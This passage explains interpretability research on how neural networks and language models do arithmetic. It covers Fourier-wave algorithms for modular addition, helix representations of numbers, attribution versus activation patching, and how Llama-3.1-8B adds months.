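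This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, but a good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves. Nanda and colleagues therefore also altered the network and measured its loss, an error measure that is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability.

| Alteration | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted formulas | Rises by 3%, with no change in accuracy |
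| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | Falls by 70% |
| Remove the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73) |

Removing the waves shows that they are necessary, and keeping only the waves shows that they are sufficient. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applied both tests to networks trained to do modular arithmetic in several artificial languages, and again found that a few waves were necessary and sufficient.

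Not every network that performs the task uses this algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work that named the algorithm the "clock", found an alternative called the "pizza", and showed that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns.

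A hypothesis also depends on the patterns an investigator knows how to look for. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent complexity came from a Fourier transform designed for addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a fixed number. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2·4 is 3⁶, which is 1. With a transform based on these exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network adds the exponents.

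### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar mechanism in three language models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered between 77% and 98% correctly. The models' internal representation of a number had a part that rose steadily with the number and parts that repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they modelled the representation as a helix with several circles.

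They tested the helix with activation patching. They ran the model on one sum, such as 23 + 45, and saved its internal activity at the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, inserted the saved activity and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 8.34 with the real activity, 7.21 with a helix fitted to that activity, and 3.09 with a polynomial that had the same number of terms. The helix therefore preserves most of what GPT-J uses for addition.

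Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models rotate the helices for the two numbers to produce a helix for their sum. In GPT-J, attention layers bring the two helices to the end of the prompt. Five layers around the middle of the network build the new helix, and the later layers convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the most important step, the calculation that turns two helices into one, although they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities. On three other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity, so the models may represent numbers in additional ways.

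Other researchers explain the same ability differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models use a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. *Close enough?* (2026) describes another study that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Each account could be right about part of the process. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that wave patterns in number representations are universal, but that models with similar patterns can still learn fundamentally different structure.

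### Attribution scores for internal components

GPT-J has more than 440,000 hidden units, and testing each by activation patching would take at least one run of the model per unit. Using attribution scores to choose which units to test takes less computation. Attribution patching computes such a score by multiplying the change in a unit's activity between two prompts by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. One backward pass gives all the slopes, so the method can score every unit at once.

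Kantamneni and Tegmark used these scores to select 1% of the units in GPT-J, then replaced the activity of all the others with its average. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the selected units' inputs with formulas based on the helix, which preserved about 75% of the performance. The scores only helped them choose which units to study. Their evidence that these units matter came from the interventions, and the fitted formulas describe what the units do.

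One can check an attribution for an internal component by carrying out the intervention whose result it estimates. *RelP* tested such estimates on 100 prompts that ask a model to complete sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to". It compared attribution patching with a version that replaces the slopes with coefficients from LRP. The table gives the correlation of each with the results of activation patching.

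| Model and component | Gradient scores | LRP-style scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention layers | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, feed-forward layers | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention layers | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 Large, feed-forward layers | 0.006 | 0.956 |

For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the gradient scores were useless, while the LRP-style scores were nearly as good as activation patching. However, the gradient scores were slightly better for the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, so checking a sample of scores by activation patching is worthwhile before relying on either method.

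Gradient scores assume that the output changes in a straight line, so they miss some effects. In the minimum function at (2, 1), for example, the slope for x1 is 0, but lowering x1 to 0 reduces the output from 4 to 0. The LRP-style version changes how gradients pass back through nonlinear operations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this version halves the gradient passed back to each of two multiplied signals, as AttnLRP does.

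Two other papers keep the gradient scores and correct them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses activation patching on a few components to estimate the errors in the other components' gradient scores and correct them.

### When the visible structure isn't the mechanism

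A clear pattern inside a model can suggest the wrong algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does this even though language models represent the months as points on a circle, which would make rotating around the circle a natural method.

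As evidence, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant internal activity from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The results also differed between questions whose totals were 9 and 21, although both totals correspond to September. A mechanism that rotated around a circle of 12 months would have lost that difference.

The same test can locate an error. The model often gives the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the tests on questions it got wrong, the copied activity still produced the correct total (30 in this example), so in those cases the mistake came after the addition.

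Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer's feed-forward part, about 0.2% of the units there. The units fall into groups, and each group's response repeats as the total increases, with a period such as 2, 5 or 10. Switching off all 28 units reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

The remaining nine percentage points show that the 28 units aren't the complete mechanism. Most of the new mistakes occurred when both numbers were large, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection left out units with longer periods. They also didn't investigate how the model converts a total such as 14 into a month, the step at which many of its errors occur.
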